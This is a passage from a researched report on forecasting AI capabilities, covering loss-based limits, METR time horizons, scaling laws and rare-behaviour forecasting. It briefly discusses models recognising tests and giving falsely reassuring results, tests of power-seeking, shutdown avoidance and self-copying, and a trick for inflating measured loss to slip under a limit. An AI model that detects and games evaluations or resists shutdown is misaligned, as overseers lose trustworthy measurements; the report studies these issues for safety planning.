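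Pachocki offers a possible answer by separating the creation of a model, which gives it latent abilities, from the later work of bringing them out. On this view, GPT-4 did provide a warning in 2023, because its base model could already reason productively in steps and OpenAI's later training drew out more of that ability. Pretraining loss would then indicate how much latent ability a model has.

This may well be right about how the models work, but it doesn't make loss a useful early warning. Nobody could tell from a loss of 0.91 how far reasoning training would go or how long it would take. If any ability that turns up later counts as having been latent, no evidence could disprove the claim. Safeguards have to match what people can actually get a model to do.

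### Whether the curve has the right shape

Some of the flat stretch may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is averaged per token, so longer tokens raise it even if the model predicts the text equally well.

Suppose a file of 4,000 bytes splits into 1,000 tokens, and a model has a loss of 0.91 per token. Its total loss over the file is 910. A new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens. A model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is now 0.96. If its reported loss per token stayed at 0.91, its total loss would have fallen by 5%, but the series of reported losses would show no progress.

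The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (loss per token ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ bytes)

Both models in the example score 0.328. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes another way to adjust scores so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. OpenAI could settle this doubt fairly easily by publishing its series in bits per byte.

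The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data. A small sample matters less for comparing models than for measuring each model's exact loss, because every model is tested on the same text. The comparison could still be misleading if that text happens to resemble the newest models' training data.

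A tokenizer change in 2024 could have hidden progress before 2026, in which case the flat part of the curve is less flat than it looks and the acceleration less sharp. But the change alone could not have caused a steep fall that began two years later. The most useful check on that fall would be figures for the same models on a second, unrelated body of text.

### Microsoft's measurement

Within days of OpenAI's post, Microsoft became the first company besides OpenAI to report a figure on the same data. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set. He put this in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He described the numbers as directly comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the data and its model uses the same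 tokenizer.

This shows that two companies can place their models on one scale if they share a test set and a tokenizer. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case and suggested that comparisons among other laboratories would need different data, with loss measured in bits per byte. Microsoft is also a shareholder and close partner of OpenAI, and it reported its own result.

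The comparison also helps explain why some people prefer loss to compute as a measure. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that Suleyman told staff in October that Microsoft's base model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the compute. The published figure is better evidence that the two models are roughly equal than that Microsoft's is stronger. But if the compute claim is correct, a compute threshold set between the two models would cover only OpenAI's, even though both predict the same code about equally well. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made the more general point that loss, unlike compute, reflects gains in efficiency.

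Nobody yet knows whether equal loss means equal ability for these two models. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft had not finished post-training its model, MAI-Base-2. Comparing the finished models on hard tasks would help test this, since the companies trained on different data. A large gap in performance would be evidence against using loss alone across companies, although differences in post-training could also cause one.

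### Limits that developers would agree not to cross

Pachocki proposes that developers agree how to evaluate models in the window from 0.70 to 0.68, and how to attack the safety cases for them, by the time anyone first uses such a model. He also proposes that they commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not exceed them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow, each with its own conditions.

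This is an if-then commitment that uses loss in place of a tested capability. Pachocki wants it partly because he expects that, as loss falls, today's methods of checking models' behaviour will become less reliable and models will get better at noticing when they are being tested. A test that a model can recognise may give a falsely reassuring result. Loss on held-out text should be harder for a base model to distort, although Pachocki does not make that argument.

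Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, restated the idea in an OpenAI statement on 30 November. They called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They described perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. The conditions for passing the first threshold, they said, should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. They also accepted that applying the standards will require some judgement.

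Neither text gives a number for the first limit. PYMNTS, a business news site, says Pachocki set no date either. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Choosing the number will be hard, partly because nobody knows the irreducible loss, or floor, for this code. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes about a fifth of the loss that a better model could still eliminate if the floor is 0.40, but almost half if it is 0.60. Pachocki warns that smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so evenly spaced limits might allow increasingly large leaps.

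A forecast would also have to be very accurate, because the window from 0.70 to 0.68 is only about 3% wide and an ordinary error could put a planned model on either side of it. A developer could handle this by checking the loss during the run and stopping before the limit, which is much harder to do with a long test of dangerous capabilities.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, assess a simple version of the plan in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. The researchers judge that it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development. One worry is that companies could game it, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z.

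A developer could raise a model's measured loss this way while losing almost none of its useful ability. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.69 learns to give a probability of one in a billion to a token that makes up 1% of the test text. The loss on each appearance of that token would be −ln(10⁻⁹), or about 20.7, which would raise the average by roughly 0.2. The model would score about 0.90, slightly better than GPT-4. Until now developers have had good reason to make loss as low as they could, but a limit would give them a reason to make it look high. An inspector who could see the loss on each token would catch this trick quickly, but might not catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think a number is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case.

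Inspection would require access that outsiders don't have. OpenAI's code is private, and only OpenAI and Microsoft have reported results on it. An independent body could run each company's base models on its own secret test text, which would also stop companies from training on it. Anthropic has published no comparable series. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations, and suggests that securities law may make publication difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its IPO ends.

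Google DeepMind researchers have a different reservation. In PYMNTS's summary, a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. A model can be good at predicting what people write and still state falsehoods, because people write them too. This is a stronger objection to calling perplexity a form of IQ than to using it as one trigger for closer testing. For dangerous capabilities, the choice of text used to measure perplexity seems a more serious problem. A model trained mainly on DNA sequences would predict OpenAI's code very badly, so its score would stay far above any threshold for closer testing, however much it could help someone design a pathogen.

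## Extrapolating trends across released models

Developers keep most of their small-run results and loss figures private, but anyone can look up how released models score on public tests. A forecaster can fit a curve to those scores and extend it without training anything. Such forecasts have been fairly accurate over a few months. However, extending the best-known trend, in METR's time horizon, over a year gave about three hours for a model that METR later measured at about twelve.

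### A few factors behind many benchmarks

Training compute is only a rough guide to capability when comparing models from different developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) addresses this by assuming that all models share a small set of underlying capabilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

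To identify the capabilities, they collected scores for 77 pretrained models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. One combination, roughly a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of it. Two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

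The method uses two equations. With the three factors written as *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃, a model's score on a new task is:

score = σ(*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃ + *c*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

and each factor depends on training compute *C*:

*S* = *θ* × log *C* + *ν*

The weights *w* and the constant *c* are the same for every model, while *θ* and *ν* vary by model family. The forecaster can calculate a released model's factors from its benchmark scores and needs only the first equation, so the method works even if the developer hasn't disclosed the compute.

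Ruan and colleagues fitted the weights to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones, including on tasks that other researchers had called emergent. Predictions from the factors had a much lower squared error than predictions from compute alone. They often located the point where scores start to rise sharply, even when based on models that did only slightly better than guessing. In May 2024 the team registered predictions for models that did not exist yet. By September they could check these predictions against 20 new models, including the largest Llama 3.1, and the forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well.

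"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" claims that ordinary benchmarks predict how well models work as agents. The paper accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks using only data from weaker models. But it held out only the top 10% of models on each collection, so this result depends on very few cases.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is more sceptical about what the factors represent. He argues that the main factor is largely a stand-in for model size, and found that an approach separating size from capability predicted unfamiliar tests better. If he is right, the factors may reveal little about a model's unusual talent for one dangerous task. Ruan and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when their forecast was less accurate for writing words in the phonetic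 alphabet, possibly because their benchmarks did not cover that skill well. The same could easily be true of troubleshooting a virology experiment.

A planned model has no benchmark scores yet, so the forecaster needs the second equation, with constants for the model's family. For a new family, no one can estimate those constants until several of its models have been tested.

### The best score a compute budget can buy

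A company or regulator may care less about a typical model than about the best that anyone could make with a given amount of pretraining compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this for six benchmarks, using scores for about 5,000 models on public leaderboards and another 2,400 that they tested themselves. Most of these models had been through post-training.

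For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve was fitted to score against the logarithm of compute, so that 98% of models at each level of compute fall below it. The 98% level was chosen instead of the highest score because a few outliers would otherwise have determined the result. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves reach 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

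They then fitted the curve to one period and checked it on models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. On average, the share of new models below the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points. These figures measure how many models scored above the curve, not how far their scores were from it, so they can't be compared directly with the errors of other methods.

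The curve stayed fairly stable on four of the six benchmarks, but in mathematics newer models kept scoring above it. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable maths score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from about 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Some of that rise may have come from training small models on more data, which takes more compute. On a test of broad knowledge, the attainable score for the same size rose only from 15% to 52%. A compute threshold based on what models could do in 2024 would therefore have gone out of date much faster for reasoning than for knowledge.

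Zhang and colleagues tested the curve only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, mostly over three-month periods. A frontier run normally goes beyond that range, so their results are more useful for judging what a smaller developer could achieve with a known budget than for predicting a company's largest model yet.

### Six ways to forecast the frontier

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), partly from Apollo Research, forecasts frontier performance, meaning the best score that any model has reached by a given date. It compares six methods, which start from either training compute or release date. Two of them convert that input directly into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert that measure into a score.

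One of the general measures is the main factor from Ruan and colleagues' approach. The other is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. Elo is convenient because nearly every public model has a rating, but it measures a model only relative to the others on the site.

The researchers tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by repeatedly fitting them to older models' scores and predicting those of newer models. The table gives the root mean square error on frontier models in percentage points, a measure that gives large errors extra weight.

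| Starting from | Directly to score | Through the general factor | Through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |

Release date did best when combined with a general measure. A date has no direct effect on what a model can do, but it presumably works because it tracks both growth in compute and improvements in methods. Some of the test windows were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

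Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three harder benchmarks, using release date and Elo because those were available for the latest models. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing real software bugs, Cybench on cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench on AI research engineering, where a score of 1 represents a human expert. They made a low forecast for models with simple tools and little elicitation, and a high forecast that included the best published results.

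| Test | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Forecast date for a strong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench use the high forecast, and the ranges are 95% intervals. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the low and high forecasts is more than three times the error in the backtest, because a model's score depends heavily on the set-up used to test it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public set-up. A forecast of a test score therefore has to state how much effort the testers will put into getting a high score.

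In November 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest published by January. That is six points below the high forecast, well within the error the backtest suggested. The low forecast of 54% was far too low as a prediction of the frontier, but Pimpale and colleagues had called it conservative and had warned that reasoning models might progress faster than either forecast.

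The comparison became harder to interpret in February 2026, when OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark. It had examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, which is below the high forecast for January. The forecasters' curve had a ceiling of 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores. The forecast was close to the reported score, but neither number is a very good measure of how well models could repair software.

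### A backtest of METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids a fixed ceiling by measuring tasks in human working time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a logistic curve to the model's chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. With *t* as the human time, the curve can be written as:

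chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The constant *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. A one-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the model may finish much faster.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's researchers suggested a doubling every three to five months for the recent period, based on only six data points.

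Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR's current method puts its horizon at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. The forecast for that date is:

60 minutes × 2^(346 / *d*)

where *d* is the doubling time in days. METR's measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Doubling time | When METR published it | Forecast for 5 February 2026 |
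|---|---|---|
| 207 days, about seven months | March 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| Five months | March 2025, as a possibility | 4.8 hours |
| Three months | March 2025, as a possibility | 14 hours |
| 131 days, the trend since 2023 | January 2026 | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days, the trend since 2024 | January 2026 | 14.8 hours |

The main trend, which doubles every seven months, gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of almost four. The observed growth corresponded to a doubling about every 97 days. The trend would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, about 13 months after a model actually did. A company that relied on it and needed a year to prepare for models at that level would not have started preparing when the model came out.

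Doubling times of three to five months gave a range from under 5 hours to 14 hours, which included the right answer. That range is too wide to schedule work by, but a company that planned for its faster end would have been ready. The doubling times of 131 and 89 days do not count as forecasts made in early 2025, because METR calculated them using models released later that year.

A stricter test starts from what METR knew just before Opus 4.6 was released. On 29 January 2026, its newest measurement was a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 73 days before Opus 4.6. Even with the fastest doubling time, 89 days, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is only 9.4 hours. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a good part of the error could have come from the starting point rather than the trend.

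### When the measurements change

*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's task set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to different testing software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated time horizon rose only from 56 to 60 minutes, but the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because of the change in tasks. Over a year, a doubling time of 109 days gives a tenfold increase, while 89 days gives a seventeenfold increase.

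METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also has trouble measuring the strongest models. The new set contains 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

In March 2026 METR made a further correction, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The original estimate almost exactly matched the table's forecast at the 89-day rate. The forecast would therefore have looked nearly perfect in February, but it was 23% too high against the corrected estimate.

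The seven-month forecast was too low both before and after these revisions. Because of such revisions, forecasters should save the data and method they used, so that they can later distinguish a wrong prediction from a change in how capabilities are measured.

Since then METR has had trouble measuring the most capable models. By May 2026 it had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest its tasks can measure reliably. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, notes that the 2019–2025 trend had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Metavert projects that models will complete tasks lasting a week by late 2026 and a month by mid-2027. METR would need much longer tasks to check either projection.

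The longer trends have moved much less than the frontier. Poleg, who runs a site that tracks such measures, lists later METR fits with doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023, both close to the January figures. A single fast year has little effect on a line fitted to seven years of data, so a long trend is stable but slow to reflect an acceleration. The choice of which period to extrapolate depends partly on a judgement about what is driving the growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

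### Cyber tasks and Epoch's index

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures cyber tasks in a similar way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models were ahead of that trend. This gap is more worrying than the error in METR's trend because safety policies set thresholds for the ability to attack computer systems.

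Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been easier to extrapolate. It combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so a model's score depends less on the flaws of any single test. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The earlier rate would have given about 158.

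This is a good result, though Epoch estimated the rate using data up to December 2025, which overlaps with the period it predicts. It also suggests that progress on the index was steady through a year in which METR's measure rose about twelvefold. These findings are compatible because the index has no natural unit, so a fixed gain in points could correspond to a large multiple in task length. But like loss, the index doesn't measure what a model at a given level could help a person do.

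### From the frontier to a single model

All the trends over time describe the frontier, and none predicts a particular training run. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, with a horizon of 121 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 a month later, and METR measured its horizon at 101 minutes. A forecast based on the frontier would have been too high for Opus 4, and the same kind of forecast was much too low for Opus 4.6. Dates and public scores don't show how large the next run will be, what data it will use or how much post-training the developer plans.

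A frontier trend can still give a developer a reasonable starting assumption. If the trend reaches a threshold in nine months and the developer expects to release one of the strongest models around then, it should assume that its model will reach the threshold unless it has a good reason not to. It could then adjust the estimate using its own small runs and post-training plans. A government has less need to know which company will reach the threshold, since it can use the date to decide when to have testers, security standards or screening of DNA orders ready.

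Forecasts based on release dates also predict risks inside companies too late. If developers use their best models internally for three months before release, and horizons double about every three months, the strongest model in use has roughly twice the horizon of the strongest public one. A company can correct for this delay using its own records, but outsiders have to guess how long it is.

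## Early measurements on small models, samples and unfinished runs

Trends across released models give a developer only a starting assumption about its own next model. To improve on it, the developer can take measurements that need little compute, using a fine-tuned small model, a sample of answers or the first part of a training run, and extrapolate from them to the danger it is worried about. These methods differ widely in how much warning they give. Researchers can fine-tune small models before a large run begins, but they can sample a model's answers only once it exists.

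### Fine-tuning small models to bring an ability forward

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's programming results only on problems that its small models sometimes solved. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case, in which every available model still does no better than guessing. When they fine-tuned models on a task, the ability appeared in weaker models than it did when they only prompted models with a few examples. Fine-tuning on more examples made it appear in even weaker models.

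They describe a model's score with a bent line:

score = *b* + *a* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

*L* is the model's pretraining loss and *b* is the score of a model that lacks the ability. The score stays at *b* until the loss falls to *E*, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope *a*. *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (ln *D*)^*α* + *c*

Researchers fit the constants to fine-tuned small models, then set *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. If *α* is 1 and the ability appears at a loss of 2.13 with 5,000 examples and 2.01 with 500, each tenfold cut in examples lowers *E* by 0.12. With five examples, the ability should then appear at a loss of about 1.77.

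Snell and colleagues fitted this law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared the forecasts with the results of larger models in the series. On all four tests, the predicted point of emergence was within 0.1 of the true one on the loss scale. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked.

| Test | Skill | How far ahead in compute | Notice if compute grows ninefold a year |
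|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 4.3 times | 8 months |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times | 7 months |
| CoLA | Judging grammar | 2.3 times | 4.5 months |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 1.9 times | 3.5 months |

Anthropic's policy gives ninefold as an example growth rate for effective compute. Even eight months would be too short for the slowest safeguards.

The standard for success was also fairly loose, since an error of 0.1 in the loss could mean being wrong by a factor of two or three in model size. In a separate experiment with Llama 2, Snell and colleagues calculated that lowering the loss by 0.15 would take about 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. One forecast on GSM8K failed even though an earlier one, based on less training, had succeeded.

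In the Llama 2 experiment, researchers attempted a real forecast. Even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of problems on APPS, a hard programming test. The researchers predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this. The largest Llama 3 model falls within that range, but Meta trained it on different data, so its results can't show whether the forecast was right.

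To apply the method to a dangerous task, a laboratory would need a few hundred worked examples of the task and would be training small models to do it. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. But the fine-tuned models' scores are useful in themselves, because someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune it too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, still gives fourfold as the method's reach and describes the forecasting of safety-relevant changes in capability as underdeveloped.

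### From a sample of attempts to a large deployment

Once a model exists, its developer can test it only a limited number of times, while users may send it billions of requests. If a behaviour has probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A behaviour with a probability of 0.001 per attempt has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 test attempts, a 63% chance in 1,000, and a nearly 100% chance in 10,000. If it never appears in 1,000 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 3,000 occurrences per million uses.

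Requests differ in how likely they are to produce a harmful answer, and much of the risk comes from the worst few. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of requests to try to predict how likely the worst request in a large deployment would be to produce a harmful answer. For each request in the sample, they calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's output probabilities, which they could do even if the model never gave that answer.

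Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If *p*(*n*) is the probability for the worst of *n* requests, then for large *n*:

−ln *p*(*n*) = *K* / *n*^*s*

Jones and colleagues estimate *K* and *s* from the ten worst requests in the sample. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (1 in 10^6) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (1 in 10^4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

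The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this method on several Claude models with automatically generated requests about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes tested, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the requests instead of focusing on the worst, was off by a factor of about 250.

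Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. An underestimate of the risk gives a developer false confidence, and the method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

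They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but it was 14 points when no prompt in the sample had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most needed. Answers to such questions may also differ from what a model would do as an agent.

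A related problem is predicting the share of tasks that a model will complete at least once in many attempts. The average success rate is misleading here because it hides differences between tasks. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, which gives an average of 15%. If it had a 15% chance on every task, it would complete 96% of them within 20 attempts, but it can actually complete no more than half.

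Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found flaws in two standard ways of making this forecast. One is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. This treats the points as independent and equally precise, but they all come from the same attempts and differ in precision. The true relationship may not be a straight line, or may become one only after more attempts than the testers can run. Some of the resulting forecasts put the success rate above 100%.

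The other method sorts tasks into bins by their observed success rate and fits a curve to the bins. The way it sets the bins puts too many tasks at the difficult end and makes it consistently underestimate success over many attempts, and therefore the danger of a jailbreak or a cyberattack.

Kazdan and colleagues assume instead that the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit it directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task. They also allocate more attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes, since a task the model has failed five times might be impossible for it or just hard. On real data from programming, mathematics and jailbreaking, their forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts were the most accurate of the methods compared, and for some models their squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

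In a simulation with 64 tasks and 256 attempts in total, the new method's typical error at 1,000 attempts was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the binning method. But the simulated difficulties were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the test favoured the new method.

Both studies assume that the future resembles the sample. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from each failure, and Jones and colleagues do not test what happens when users' requests change. A determined attacker could succeed much sooner than either method predicts. The forecasts can also be made only after training, in time for a decision about release or wider internal use.

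### Predicting the returns from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a forecast of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a curve that could predict its results. They settled on an S-shaped one:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*_max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*s*)

*R* is the success rate after *C* hours of chip time, and *R*₀ is the rate at the start. *R*_max is the ceiling the rate approaches, *M* is the chip time needed for half the possible gain, and *s* sets how steeply the rate rises.

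The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely matched the success rate in the second half of the run. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 chip-hours to predict the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings on the success rate that varied by about 2 percentage points either way.

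Because the curve flattens, predicting the second half may be easier than it sounds. Suppose the success rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, *M* is 10,000 hours and *s* is 1. The rate would be 53% after 50,000 hours and 56% after 100,000, so a prediction of no change would be off by only three points. Developers also increase this kind of training by much more than a factor of two. Khatri and colleagues cite a rise of more than tenfold in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

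The method is most useful for comparing training approaches. Some approaches that looked better early on had lower ceilings, and the curves could show this before the full run. But each curve applies to only one model and one set of training data. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that would predict a larger model's results before its reinforcement learning begins.

They also measured success on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. In their main run, scores on a separate mathematics competition rose along with success on the held-out problems. But in runs that used fewer problems at each step, scores on outside tests stopped improving while success on the held-out problems kept rising.

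The later study *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much less regularity outside the training subject. The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming but did not help on every task. Predictions from curves fitted to the early part of training varied in accuracy with the training mix and the subject of the test.

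The measured effect of training also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Cheng and colleagues found that training most often raised the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the Qwen model rarely solved before training, the single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The Gemma model got worse at BoxNet on a single attempt but better over many attempts.

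Cheng and colleagues explain this as a change in which strategies a model prefers. On 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. The model will do worse on other tasks that need a strategy training has made rarer, and better on those that need one it has made more common. A smooth curve for mathematics therefore doesn't show whether the same training is making a model better at cyberattacks. A developer would have to test cyberattack ability separately during the run, measuring the model's success with many attempts as well as with one.

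### Testing checkpoints before the run ends

Checkpoint tests can show that a model already has an ability. If a half-trained model guides novices through a difficult laboratory task, the developer knows that the weights need stronger protection and can stop or delay the run. A poor result is much less informative, because the model may gain the ability later in training.

A checkpoint also tends to do worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the model. Lourie and colleagues found that lowering it in their small runs reduced the squared error of their loss forecasts by 98%. For a fairer test, a developer can copy the checkpoint, lower the learning rate on the copy and give it some post-training. This takes compute and staff time away from the main run, so it is practical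 only at a few points.

Fine-tuning could make checkpoints more useful for forecasting. Snell and colleagues fitted their law to checkpoints from a single run, and compute within a run is roughly proportional to time. If forecasts work up to four times the compute used so far, the developer of a 100-day run could learn around day 25 that an ability will appear by the end. If they work only up to twice the compute, the developer would have to wait until around day 50.

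A narrow test can also detect a change that is hard to see in the overall loss. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how well models use the earlier part of a long text to predict what comes next. To isolate that skill, the researchers subtracted the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th. This difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

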